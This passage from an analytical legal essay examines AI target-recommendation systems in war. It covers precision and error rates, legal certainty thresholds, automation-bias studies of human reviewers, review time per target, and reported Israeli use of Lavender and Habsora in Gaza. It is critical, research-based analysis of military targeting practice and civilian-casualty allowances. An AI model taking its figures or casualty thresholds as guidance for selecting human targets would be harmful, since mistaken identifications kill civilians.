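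The warning has to concern the kind of output the commander is using. A known fault in recognising lorries would not stop her relying on phone data, and a notice on every screen that "errors are possible" is too general to be of much use to her. If such a notice counted as a warning, a force could shift the whole risk to its officers with one line of text. A specific warning also gives her something to report. Once she has told headquarters about the two mistaken flags, her superiors cannot claim they did not know if they leave the system in use and another commander relies on it.

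## How often a target recommendation may be wrong

A system with no known defect will still list some civilians as fighters, so the commander needs to know how often it is wrong and how much error the law allows. Both are hard to establish, partly because the same system can score very well on one measure and badly on another.

### One system, four percentages

Suppose 100,000 men live in a district and 5,000 of them are fighters. A system finds 90 per cent of the fighters and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other men.

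| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fighters | 4,500 | 500 | 5,000 |
| Civilians | 4,750 | 90,250 | 95,000 |
| Total | 9,250 | 90,750 | 100,000 |

Testers could report any of these figures:

- The overall accuracy, or share of all the men whom the system classifies correctly, is about 95 per cent.
- The rate of missed targets, or share of fighters it fails to flag, is 10 per cent.
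- The false alarm rate, or share of civilians it flags, is 5 per cent.
- The precision, or share of flagged men who really are fighters, is about 49 per cent.

The commander watching the house needs the precision, because the system has already flagged the man and she wants to know how likely he is to be a fighter. With no other evidence, the chance is slightly less than even. The overall accuracy is almost useless to her, because a program that flagged nobody would classify 95,000 men correctly, which is more than this system's 94,750. The 500 missed fighters can still attack her force, but they are not evidence about this man. The rate of missed schools would matter most for a program that finds schools so that planners can avoid them.

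The precision is low because civilians outnumber fighters by 19 to 1, so 5 per cent of the civilians is more people than 90 per cent of the fighters. To reach 90 per cent precision while finding the same fighters, the system could flag only 500 civilians, about one in 190.

The false alarm rate is easy to confuse with the share of flagged people who are civilians. Wolf defines the "rate of false positives" as the first but uses it for the second in a worked example. If a force reports an error rate of 10 per cent, as sources did for Israel's Lavender system, a commander should ask what it is 10 per cent of. In this district, a false alarm rate of 10 per cent would put 9,500 civilians on the list, whereas a list that was 10 per cent civilians would include about 500.

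The word "precision" also causes confusion because people use it to describe weapons as well. Articles of War's *Warification and the Illusion of Precision* points out that a strike can technically be "precise" if it hits its intended target. By that definition, a strike that hits a schoolteacher can be precise if the schoolteacher was the intended target.

A list that is 49 per cent precise can still be valuable. A man picked at random has a 5 per cent chance of being a fighter, and a man on the list is almost ten times as likely to be one, which is a good reason to observe him with a camera. If an independent source then correctly confirms 90 per cent of the listed fighters and wrongly confirms 20 per cent of the listed civilians as fighters, 4,050 fighters and 950 civilians remain, and the precision rises to 81 per cent.

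### The people just above the cutoff

Precision also depends on the score a person needs to be listed. Wolf illustrates this with a strict setting that lists only people who show every suspicious feature. Of the people it lists, 99 per cent are targets, but it misses half of all targets. A looser setting finds more targets but also lists more civilians.

In the invented district, the strict setting would list 2,500 fighters and about 25 civilians. The looser setting in the table would add 2,000 fighters and 4,725 civilians, so about 70 per cent of the people added would be civilians. The average for the whole list does not show that a man with a very high score is almost certainly a fighter, while a man who only just made the list is probably not.

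In Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, a fictional account of an AI-assisted strike, software scores residents from 1 to 10 and classes everyone with a seven or more as a member of the enemy army. A man called Christo scores exactly seven, and the analyst has three minutes to review the evidence. A commander given this recommendation should ask how often people who scored exactly seven turned out to be fighters. The figure for everyone who scored seven to ten would probably make the recommendation look more reliable than it is.

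### How certain the law requires her to be

Even if the commander knows that the chance is 81 per cent, the presumption of civilian status in Article 50(1) gives no figure to compare this with. Its drafters in the 1970s could not agree on anything more exact. *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting* (Schmitt and Schauss, 2019) describes two amendments that the delegates rejected. Australia's would have kept the presumption in place until somebody had established the person's status, and one from Belgium and the United Kingdom would have kept it until there were reasonable grounds to suppose that he was about to commit a hostile act.

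States have since read the rule in different ways. The legal scholar Adil Haque compares their readings in Just Security's *Ambiguity in the Conduct of Hostilities*. The Netherlands gives a person the benefit of any uncertainty, and Spain has a similar standard. France and the United Kingdom apply the presumption only when there is "substantial doubt", and add that it does not override a commander's duty to protect her troops.

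The United States denied that customary law contained any presumption of civilian status until 2023, when the Pentagon revised its Law of War Manual. Commanders must now presume that a person is protected unless the available information indicates otherwise. They may still attack despite some doubt if they act in good faith and take feasible precautions to verify the target. Michael Schmitt, a former US Air Force lawyer, welcomes both changes in *Handling Uncertainty in the Law of Attack* (Articles of War, 2023).

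Two stricter-sounding phrases come from American orders and policy. The rules of engagement that US troops carried in Iraq required "reasonable certainty" for positive identification. A 2013 policy on counterterrorism strikes away from active battlefields required "near certainty" about both the target and the absence of civilian casualties. A government can tighten or drop such policies, as the US did in Somalia. Schmitt and Schauss argue that the positive identification standard does not show that the law itself requires a fixed level of certainty.

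*Killing in the Fog of War* (Haque 2012) argues that the law should, at a minimum, forbid a soldier to intentionally kill someone without a reasonable belief that the person is a combatant. In the later article, Haque says this belief needs "a clear preponderance of reliable evidence". Above this minimum, the certainty he requires depends on how much harm a mistake in either direction would do. Schmitt and Schauss summarise his example of a soldier who sees three armed men. If the men are about to attack a much larger number of people, reasonable belief is enough. If they pose no immediate threat to anyone, the soldier must be reasonably convinced that they are insurgents, which is Haque's highest level of certainty.

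Haque's argument rests partly on the moral claim that killing an innocent person is worse than sparing a dangerous one who may go on to kill. *Deontological Distinction in War* (2019) replies that the minimum standard should be a preponderance of the evidence, and that adding this moral distinction on top of that minimum counts it twice. The two positions are close in practice, since both rule out attacking someone who is more likely to be a civilian than a fighter.

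Schmitt and Schauss reject a single threshold. In their view, a commander may accept more uncertainty the more valuable the target is. They express this as a comparison of expected values, and a simplified version shows where it leads. Let *p* be the probability that the man is a fighter, *G* the value of killing him if he is, and *H* the weight given to the harm if he is a civilian. If the weapon is sure to kill him, the attack passes their test when

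*pG* > (1 − *p*)*H*, which is the same as *p* > *H* / (*G* + *H*).

When the gain *G* and the harm *H* are equal, the commander needs a probability above 50 per cent that the recommendation is right. If the harm weighs four times as much as the gain, as it might with a minor fighter, she needs more than 80 per cent. But if the man may be a leader whose death would be worth four times the harm, more than 20 per cent is enough, so almost four in five such attacks could kill a civilian.

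Schmitt and Schauss warn against using their formula as arithmetic, and they agree that nobody may attack on mere speculation. But the formula sets no higher minimum, which conflicts with the Galić judgment. Under Galić, an attacker may not target a person when it is not reasonable to believe that he is a combatant, and that belief is not reasonable when the evidence is four to one against it. In 2016 Schmitt himself, with two colleagues, urged the Pentagon to recognise a presumption of civilian status whenever the preponderance of evidence pointed that way or the officer was not "fairly confident". Haque's structure therefore seems better. Under it, the value of the target can affect how much certainty the commander needs, but it can't justify attacking someone who is probably a civilian.

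On this view, the flag with 49 per cent precision is never enough by itself to justify an attack. An 81 per cent probability might justify attacking a man who seems about to fire a rocket, but not one who may be guarding a storeroom. In his later work, Haque also requires evidence weighty enough to justify forming a belief at all, so an 81 per cent score based on two phone calls might be insufficient even if the same score based on months of observation would be sufficient.

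A very high error rate could make the whole method unlawful. Wolf writes that using the system may amount to an indiscriminate attack if false positives are extremely common and the operators do not correct them, but does not say what error rate would be too high.

### Whether the doubt counts again in the weighing

Suppose the commander concludes that there is a 70 per cent chance the man is a fighter, and reasonably treats him as one. Three civilians are in the house with him. She has to decide whether the 30 per cent chance that he is also a civilian affects her proportionality assessment.

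One view is that the chance of a wrong target recommendation does not reduce the military advantage a commander weighs against incidental harm. Sari explains in *Indiscriminate attacks and the proportionality rule* that the principle of distinction comes first, and that incidental harm is an undesired consequence of an attack directed at a military objective. It would follow that once a commander has reasonably identified her target as a fighter, she weighs, for example, three incidental deaths against the full advantage of killing a fighter.

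Schmitt and Schauss would count the doubt again by multiplying the military advantage by the probability that the identification is correct. The commander would then weigh three deaths against 70 per cent of the advantage, which is equivalent to weighing 4.3 deaths against the full advantage. If she also counted the 30 per cent chance that the man himself is a civilian, as the formula for the imagined strike did, the figure would be 3.3 / 0.7, or about 4.7. A commander who would accept at most four deaths to kill someone known to be a fighter of his rank would approve the strike if she ignored the doubt, but refuse it on either of these calculations.

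It is fair to count the same doubt twice, because it affects two separate questions, whether the commander may aim at the man and how much she can expect to gain by killing him. Prosecutors in the trial of the Croatian general Ante Gotovina argued similarly that, when a weapon is inaccurate, the anticipated advantage depends on the chance of destroying the target. If a commander must allow for the chance that a shell will miss, it would be odd to ignore the chance that it will hit the wrong man.

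If a force carries out 100 attacks at 70 per cent certainty, about 30 of the people it aims at will be civilians. If doubt counts only when identifying the target, their deaths never appear in any proportionality assessment.

Experts disagree about whether to count the man as possible civilian harm. The majority view in the Tallinn Manual 2.0, a guide to the law of cyber operations, is that an attacker must count harm in full if she expects it and ignore it if it is speculative. A minority would discount harm by its probability, and Schmitt and Schauss agree with them. A manual on air and missile warfare counts only harm that is more likely than not. Under that test, a 30 per cent chance that the man is a civilian would not count as expected harm at all, but the discount on the military advantage would remain.

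*Collateral Kids* argues that when a leader is in a building with several unidentified people, the commander must presume that they are civilians unless conclusive evidence shows otherwise, even if some are probably his bodyguards. A recommendation system can undermine this presumption. If it labels two of three companions as fighters and the software removes them from the casualty estimate, the estimate falls from three to one. With a precision of 49 per cent, at least one of those labels is probably wrong.

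### Why a tested average can stop being true

The system in the example could become much less reliable without any change to its software. If most of the fighters leave the district and only 1,000 remain among 100,000 men, it will flag 900 fighters and 4,950 civilians. Its precision falls from 49 to 15 per cent, although it still finds 90 per cent of the fighters and flags 5 per cent of the civilians. In a camp where half the men are fighters, the same system would be about 95 per cent precise. A force that tested it only in the camp would greatly overestimate its precision in the district.

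Performance can also depend on the weather or the light. Suppose a program identifies 90 per cent of vehicles correctly in 950 clear images, but only 30 per cent in 50 foggy ones. Its average is 87 per cent, but a commander who relied on that figure in fog would be wrong most of the time. Klaudia Klonowska, who wrote a doctoral thesis on these systems, said in an interview with the University of Amsterdam (2026) that if a system fails in rain, its users need to know.

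Klonowska also describes how engineers constantly adjust the data, models and interface while working beside commanders. She calls this "tinkering" and thinks it is necessary, but says forces usually cannot test the updated systems adequately. Earlier test results may therefore not apply to the version a commander is using.

### What the published figures show

Armed forces have published very little about the accuracy of their systems. The best-known figures, from 2024, concern Project Maven. In tests, its software identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts working with the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps. In bad conditions, the software's accuracy fell below 30 per cent.

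These numbers are now out of date, and they are of little use for judging the imagined strike, because recognising a vehicle in an image is a different task from deciding whether a man belongs to an armed group. A single percentage of correct identifications also does not show how many of the errors were false alarms.

Later figures mostly concern speed. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research organisation, reports in *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* that Maven's software has improved dramatically since exercises in 2023 and 2024, but it gives no newer accuracy rate. In those exercises, about 20 people matched the performance of a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 staff during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. CSIS also says the software speeds up decisions without any loss of analytical rigour, but the staffing comparison cannot establish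 that.

The Pentagon has also reported that new AI tools cut the time needed to validate information about civilians by 97 per cent in an Army exercise. Shoker and Dorsey (2026) reply in *Testing the Limits* that nobody has independently verified this and that saving time does not necessarily improve accuracy. If a check that used to take an hour took less than two minutes, a commander would want to know whether it still caught the same mistakes.

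### Comparing machines with people

People make the same kind of error, sometimes even when they have plenty of time. In September 2015, coalition aircraft destroyed two homes in Mosul and killed four members of the Razzo family. Analysts had watched 95 minutes of drone video, spread over three days. They saw unarmed men opening a gate for cars and took this as evidence that Islamic State controlled access to the site. Haque points out in the Just Security article that men at a gate are equally consistent with a family home, so the video did not help to verify anything.

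The journalists Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal investigated more than 100 coalition strikes in northern Iraq in 2016 and 2017 and found that one in five had killed civilians, more than 31 times the rate the coalition acknowledged. Many of the deaths seemed to result from flawed or outdated intelligence, but other civilians died because they were near a genuine target, so one in five is not the rate of mistaken identity. It also can't be compared with Maven's 60 per cent, which is a test score for recognising objects.

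A fair comparison would measure the precision of analysts and software on the same cases, with the same deadline. Wolf argues that if the analysts wrongly flagged fewer civilians, using them would be a possible precaution, though the force would have to weigh it against their slower pace. The same reasoning would favour the software if it made fewer of these errors.

Even if an AI system has a lower error rate than human analysts, it might not make fewer mistakes. Klonowska notes that AI can make errors on a much larger scale because it produces targets so quickly. If analysts propose 10 names a day and 10 per cent are wrong, they list one civilian a day. A system that proposes 200 names a day with a 5 per cent error rate lists 10. A commander deciding whether to strike one house needs the error rate, but the officers who decide how many names the system may produce also need the total number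 of errors.

### What the commander should be told

Poor understanding of how analysts reach their conclusions can lead officers to put too much weight on weak intelligence, as *The Overlooked Importance of Intelligence Analysis in IHL* warns. For a target recommendation, a useful summary of the tests would fit on one screen. It should give:

- the precision for people with scores close to this man's, and the number of cases behind it;
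- where and when the testers collected those cases, and what share of the people there were fighters;
- the conditions in which the system does worse;
- the version they tested, and what engineers have changed since;
- how they established who really was a fighter.

For example, the screen might show that of 200 men in the coastal towns who scored between 80 and 90 last spring, later evidence confirmed 150 as fighters. That is a precision of 75 per cent, and with 200 cases the true figure probably lies between about 69 and 80 per cent. If the testers had confirmed 15 of only 20 cases, the precision would also be 75 per cent, but the true figure could easily be anywhere from 53 to 89 per cent. A commander who sees only "75 per cent" cannot know which range applies, and at the low end of the wider range, nearly half the men with such scores would not be fighters.

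How the testers determined which recommendations were correct matters just as much. If a force recorded every man it killed as a fighter, its system would appear to make no mistakes.

Shoker and Dorsey also want states to test the model together with its data, display, operators and pace of work, rather than the software alone, because a model that does well on a fixed set of questions may do much worse when people have seconds to judge each of thousands of outputs. If the 81 per cent in the example depends on analysts checking every name against a separate source, it holds only as long as they have time to do so.

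## Whether human review catches machine errors, and how much time it needs

Armed forces that use these systems usually stress that a person approves every strike. That approval protects civilians only if the person notices the system's errors. Witnesses told the US Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control, as Oliverio reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026).

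Reviewers can trust a machine too much or too little. An analyst with automation bias might approve the schoolteacher's name because the system proposed it, which psychologists call an error of commission. He might also overlook children in the yard because a program that warns of civilians raised no alarm, which is an error of omission. Algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject correct automated advice, can be just as deadly. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the example of the USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. According to the paper, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

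Automation bias has several familiar causes. *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) draws on the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's finding that people in a hurry judge by what is in front of them and neglect what they would have to look for. A list of targets is already on the screen, but finding a reason to doubt one of them may take an hour. Fear of blame is another cause. An analyst who overrides the system and lets a fighter go may have to answer for it personally, while one who approves a wrong name can blame the software.

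*The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence research institute RUSI, attributes the hurried reviews reported in Gaza to automation bias, pressure to approve many targets, and fatigue. The last two have little to do with software. An analyst who approves a name because his superiors count approvals may already know that the system is unreliable, so teaching him about automation bias would not help much.

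### Why rare errors are harder to catch

A system's errors may be harder for reviewers to catch when the system is more accurate. A 2016 research review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with automation that was always highly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. Checking probably stops seeming worthwhile when errors are rare. An analyst who reviews 50 names a day sees five errors a day if the system is wrong 10 per cent of the time, but only one every two days if it is wrong 1 per cent of the time.

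Suppose, in a hypothetical case, that a system makes 10 errors in every 100 recommendations and reviewers catch 8 of them, so 2 get through. A better system makes only 1 error per 100, but its reviewers have grown used to approving recommendations and catch only a fifth of the errors, so an average of 0.8 per 100 get through. The better system is still safer per recommendation, and it would be foolish to choose the worse one to keep reviewers alert. But a planner who assumed that reviewers would still catch four in five errors would expect only 0.2 per 100 to get through, a quarter of the actual rate.

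### Cadets, civilians and enemy aircraft

The best-documented experiment on military reviewers built on an earlier one on the public. In 2022 Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023, published in a journal in 2024) reports that people who knew a little about AI were the most likely to rely on it too much, while those who knew more were better at judging when to trust it.

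In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 US Army cadets at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Each participant had to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. Participants did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten rounds with a time limit of 10 or 7 seconds. In the five easier rounds, they could see enough of the aircraft to work out the answer. In the harder ones, one of the three features could be completely hidden.

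Participants first gave their own answer. In most rounds they then received advice and could keep or change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still undergoing testing. They assigned right and wrong advice at random, so about half of it was wrong. The main results concern AI advice in the easier rounds, where a careful participant could have spotted wrong advice.

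| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Changed to the wrong answer on AI advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Did not change their answer when the advice was right | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Estimated share of wrong advice that changed an answer | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The figures of 3.9 and 9.0 per cent understate how often wrong advice misled participants, because they are shares of all rounds, including those in which the AI was right and nobody could make this mistake. Kahn and colleagues therefore also analysed only the rounds with wrong advice, adjusting for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and attitudes to AI. In this analysis, wrong advice changed a cadet's answer about one time in twelve and a civilian's more than one time in six. Given the sample sizes, the true rate could plausibly be between 4.4 and 12.1 per cent for cadets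 and between 15.0 and 21.3 per cent for civilians.

Even these rates include rounds in which wrong advice merely confirmed a wrong answer the participant had already picked. During practice, cadets had identified 77 per cent of the aircraft correctly. If their first answers in the easier rounds were about as accurate, wrong advice led them to abandon a right answer roughly 11 per cent of the time.

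The figures of about 45 per cent need more caution. Kahn and colleagues call them algorithm aversion and conclude that people rejected correct advice far more often than they accepted wrong advice. But they counted a rejection whenever a participant did not switch after correct advice, even though someone whose first answer was already right had no reason to switch. About half of the cadets' 516 rounds had correct advice. If 77 per cent of their first answers were right, then in some 200 of the 229 cases counted as rejections, the cadet probably agreed with the AI. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the system from confidence in one's own answer. The experiment therefore does not show that officers reject nearly half of the good advice they get.

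Cadets changed their answer nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, and whether it was an AI or a human made little difference. Trusting a tested source more is sensible, but in this experiment the description had no connection with whether the advice was right. This matters for the view that a commander may rely on her force's assurances, because officers might respond in the same way to a register that somebody has wrongly marked as verified.

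Kahn and colleagues think West Point's training probably helped, but they cannot prove it. The cadets differed from the civilians in other ways and took the test three years later, when more people had used AI. The course director invited cadets to take part for a small amount of course credit, and fewer than half did.

The larger problem in applying this experiment to the commander at the house is that a cadet could catch the AI's mistake by looking at the aircraft's tail, while rereading the schoolteacher's phone records would not reveal the system's mistake. The cadets also worked ten rounds rather than a full shift, and nobody died if they were wrong. Because half the advice was wrong, the experiment could not test what happens when a nearly perfect system makes a rare mistake. It also did not test errors of omission, because participants had no chance to correct a system that stayed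 silent.

### What serving personnel do

A much larger study used a more realistic task. For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a close replica of an AI system used in military targeting and tested it in two experiments on 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the system. The difference was largest when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information.

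Shereshevsky concludes that there was no evidence of automation bias, and rightly complains that legal scholars often assume the bias without testing for it. But a lower approval rate does not show that reviewers can tell right recommendations from wrong ones. Suppose they approve 80 per cent of human recommendations and 70 per cent of the AI's, whether or not the recommendation is right. They are warier of the AI, so fewer strikes go ahead and fewer civilians die, but the share of wrong names is the same among the approved targets as it was among all those recommended. An experiment has to compare how often reviewers approve right recommendations with how often they approve wrong ones.

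The extra detail could correct an unreasonable aversion by helping people recognise a sound recommendation, but it could also replace that aversion with automation bias by leading them to approve a wrong one. Kahn and colleagues cite research suggesting that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. In the second-hand phone case, a neat summary of the suspicious calls would make the mistake more convincing.

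These results and the reports from Gaza of 20-second approvals could both be accurate. Volunteers in an experiment have no queue of targets to get through and no superior waiting for the total. A reader commenting on Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), a blog post about the study, similarly wondered whether the participants had behaved differently because they were under scrutiny.

Senior American officers also report limited trust in AI. For *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) asked officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023 to rate nine invented cases of AI use in a large war, whose features varied at random. On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust rose from 0.59 for the least accurate systems to 0.70 for the most accurate. It was 0.59 for fully autonomous systems and 0.68 for those that shared control with a person, and it fell to 0.47 in cases where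 the use of AI led to the most civilian deaths.

The survey measured officers' stated trust, not whether they would catch a mistake. The officers also knew how accurate each hypothetical system was, but a commander reviewing a real recommendation often doesn't know the system's accuracy. Lushenko cites research finding that people and AI together can do worse than the better of the two alone. A reviewer who overrules an accurate system at random, for example, makes its target list worse.

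### Twenty-nine minutes for each target

None of these experiments measured how long a good review takes. The published figures on time concern how fast forces can produce and strike targets. According to CSIS, the Maven Smart System helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran in 2026, ten times as many as they could have managed without it. A former Israeli military leader said software had cut a week's search for hidden rocket launchers and tunnels to 30 minutes, NZ Herald reported. Human Rights Watch notes that the British army presented its ASGARD prototype, which it tested in Estonia in 2025, as a way to cut the targeting process from hours or days to minutes.

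Staffing has also fallen, at least in the Maven exercises, where about 20 people matched a cell of more than 2,000. As an illustration, 20 people working for 24 hours on 1,000 targets would have 20 × 24 × 60 = 28,800 person-minutes, or about 29 per target. If each person worked only 12 hours, they would have about 14 per target. The number of people who checked the targets in Iran is not public and was probably much higher than 20.

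The 29 minutes usually have to be split among several people. At the imagined house, the commander, an analyst, a camera operator and the officer who called the informant each spent ten minutes on the check, a total of 40 person-minutes, and the informant never answered. The 29 minutes may also have to cover the choice of weapon, the casualty estimate and the legal advice.

Preparing targets before a war leaves far more time for each one. If the same 20 people had spent eight hours a day on the 1,000 targets for sixty days before the war, they would have had more than nine hours for each. Israel has organised its work this way. RUSI's *Israel's Targeting AI* describes a directorate of hundreds of soldiers and analysts that builds up a bank of targets before a conflict, so that the military does not run short once fighting starts.

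On the day of the attack, the staff then need to confirm only that nothing has changed. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 targets come from such a bank and each gets a ten-minute recheck. The rechecks take 9,000 of the 28,800 minutes, which leaves more than three hours for each of the 100 new targets. A thousand strikes in a day therefore do not prove that the review was careless. An investigator would want to know how many targets were new, how old the other files were, and whether anyone did the rechecks. The advantage also shrinks as a war goes on, because the force uses up its bank and depends more on newly found targets.

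### What a force does with the time it saves

Faster software could in principle leave people more time to think. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who was Project Maven's founding director, said that before these tools his staff spent about 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. In an hour's work on one target, that would be roughly 58 minutes of collection and 2 of analysis. Suppose software cuts collection to 6 minutes. The force could then finish work on the target in 8 minutes, with the same 2 minutes of analysis, or it could take 30 minutes, half the old time, and spend 24 of them on analysis.

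Which of these happens depends on what the commanders want, and cannot be inferred from figures about speed alone. Checking can also use up the time saved. Amoroso and colleagues discuss proposals to use AI to detect a nuclear attack, where a missile may hit less than 30 minutes after launch. Somebody would have to verify the AI's warning, because a false alarm could start a nuclear war. If the AI recognised the launch five minutes sooner but verification took seven minutes, leaders would have two minutes less to decide than before.

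### Who caused the hurry

The duty to verify requires a commander to do only what is feasible, so she may check less when the enemy creates the urgency. If rockets are landing on her troops, for example, she may skip a check that would take an hour.

Human Rights Watch would not make the same allowance for a force that has chosen to use AI in a way that leaves too little time to verify targets. Amoroso and colleagues similarly distinguish nuclear warning, where the missile's flight time limits the time for review, from Gaza, where superiors reportedly expected reviewers to keep pace with the machine.

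Military planners would reply that they usually have good reason to attack quickly. A slow attack gives the enemy time to move its launchers, hide its commanders and shoot back, which may cost the lives of soldiers and of the civilians they protect. If the enemy uses AI to act faster, a force that refuses to do so may lose. CSIS points out that the US military struggled for decades to strike the right targets quickly enough to matter, partly because it had far more footage than its people could watch. One commercial satellite company estimated in 2022 that a single analyst would need 85 years to go through one day of its images. Faster software may also reveal civilians in footage that nobody would otherwise have watched.

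This is a good case for speed in general, but it justifies haste only for some targets. A mobile launcher may fire within minutes, while a warehouse will usually still be there tomorrow. The difference is less clear on the opening day of a war, when the enemy may empty the warehouse once the bombing starts and the attacker may have good reason to hit everything at once. But a force that chose the date of the attack could have checked the warehouse in the weeks before. A court could ask whether the force would have lost anything by spending another hour on that target or by starting the check a week earlier. If not, the need for speed does not excuse a rushed check.

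Human Rights Watch's argument is therefore persuasive for planned campaigns, though it applies more directly to the armed forces than to each officer. When a commander receives 200 files and a deadline, her state has created the time pressure and should not escape responsibility because of it. She can still decline to approve a file, because the law permits attacks on lawful targets but does not require them.

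Shereshevsky and the legal scholar Yuval Shany see a further danger in this permission. Armed forces have often left lawful targets alone because they lacked the staff to find and attack them all. Shereshevsky gives the hypothetical example of human analysts who identify 100 lawful targets a year and an AI system that produces 50 a day, or more than 18,000 a year. Even if every strike met the legal test, the total destruction could be far greater than before. The new rules they propose include presuming that an AI-assisted strike is illegal if the civilian harm exceeds a fixed threshold, and allowing such strikes only against high-value targets. Shereshevsky admits that high-value targets would be hard to define, and that a defender might respond by placing more of its forces among civilians. The argument is theoretical, since nobody knows how much less destructive a war like the one in Gaza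 would have been without AI.

### What might make review better

Most proposed remedies have not gone through a test on people who review targets, so the evidence for them is indirect.

**Judging before seeing the advice.** Reviewers who write down their own opinion before seeing the system's answer may be less likely to drift towards it. All the participants in the West Point experiment judged first, and the cadets resisted most of the wrong advice. But no group saw the advice first, so the experiment cannot show that the order helped. The order is also hard to arrange in targeting, where a man has a file only because the system flagged him. A force could show the reviewer the evidence without the score or the label "fighter", and mix in files on people the system did not flag. This would take longer, and it would not help if the evidence itself were misleading.

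**Seeded errors.** Airport security services insert pictures of weapons into luggage scans to see whether staff notice them. A force could slip files with known mistakes into the reviewers' queue, with a safeguard to prevent any of them from leading to a strike. As with tests of the software itself, it would need many cases to measure reliably how often reviewers catch errors. Planting errors might also keep reviewers alert, because they would meet mistakes more often than an accurate system makes them. The review by Lyell and Coiera gives this some support, but no study has tried it with targeting staff. The planted mistakes would have to resemble the real ones, because reviewers who catch corrupted records may still miss a phone that has changed owners.

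**Tracking overrides.** Counting how often reviewers reject a recommendation is easy, and a very low rate can show that they are missing errors. If testers know that 10 per cent of a system's recommendations are wrong and the reviewers reject only 1 per cent, they are catching at most a tenth of the errors. A higher rate is harder to interpret. Suppose two shifts each review 100 recommendations, of which 10 are wrong, and each shift rejects 10. If one rejects 8 wrong recommendations and 2 right ones, while the other rejects 1 wrong recommendation and 9 right ones, their override rates are identical even though the first shift catches far more errors. A force needs planted errors or later evidence about the targets to detect the difference.

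**Training.** The cadets' results are encouraging, but they come from a comparison of two different groups of people, not from a trial of a course. Amoroso and colleagues want training to make operators thoughtfully sceptical, not just familiar with the procedure. They also warn of "selective adherence", in which people accept advice when it fits what they already believe. An analyst who generally distrusts the software may still accept its assessments of men from a neighbourhood he considers hostile. A useful course would therefore have him practise on cases where the system is wrong but he would like it to be right.

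Marijan argues in *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* that reviewers need enough time, authority and institutional support to question a recommendation instead of just approving it. For example, superiors could stop judging analysts by the number of targets they approve and avoid punishing reasonable overrides that turn out to be mistaken. Amoroso and colleagues suggest that the software should slow down when the stakes are high. It could also hold back new files until a reviewer has time to check them properly. No published experiment establishes how many files a person can review before missing more errors, but a force could find out by planting the same kinds of mistakes early and late in a shift.

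## Gaza: the reported use of Lavender and Habsora

Much of what outsiders know about how people review AI target recommendations in a real war comes from Gaza. On 7 October 2023, attackers led by Hamas, the armed group that ruled the territory, killed about 1,200 people in Israel and took roughly 250 hostages. Israel responded with a bombing campaign in which two systems helped analysts find targets. Habsora, Hebrew for "the Gospel", suggests buildings and other objects as targets. Lavender holds data on people and, according to officers who used it, scores how likely each one is to be a fighter. The Israeli military confirms that both tools exist, but its account of how analysts used them is very different from what some of its officers have told reporters.

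### What six officers told +972 Magazine

*'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and its sister publication Local Call, gave the first detailed account. Six unnamed intelligence officers who had served in the war and worked with AI-generated targets said that Lavender rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100. It had learned the features of known members of Hamas and of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, another armed group, and looked for them in the rest of the population. Anyone who scored above a threshold became a potential target. Four of the officers said the list of potential targets had reached about 37,000 people, most of them supposed junior fighters.

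About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and found that 90 per cent were affiliated with Hamas. The army then allowed officers to adopt Lavender's lists without examining the intelligence behind them. For junior targets, the only remaining identity check was to confirm that the person was male. B., a senior officer, said he spent about 20 seconds on each name and got through dozens a day.

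Other programs linked each man to a family home. One, "Where's Daddy?", alerted officers when he entered it. The officers said the army usually bombed junior fighters at home at night, with unguided bombs that brought down the whole house. One said the army allowed up to 15 civilian deaths in a strike on a junior fighter, and another said up to 20. The army accepted more than 100 civilian deaths in strikes on some senior commanders.

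The six accounts are not fully consistent. An officer called E. said the mass bombing of junior fighters lasted only a week or two, mainly because the army wanted to save bombs. If so, it was nearly over when the army approved the automatic use of Lavender's lists. Another source said the lists did not include everyone Lavender had marked until a few weeks later, after ground troops entered Gaza. Their accounts may differ because the officers served in different units and saw different parts of the campaign, but it is unclear how many of the 37,000 people the army ever tried to kill.

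The Guardian published a similar report at the same time. Fortune (2024) reported that +972 had shared its sources' accounts with the newspaper, so the Guardian's report is not separate evidence.

### Two investigations from December 2024

The New York Times drew on broader evidence. *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024) is based on dozens of military records and interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials, more than 25 of whom had helped to vet, approve or strike targets.

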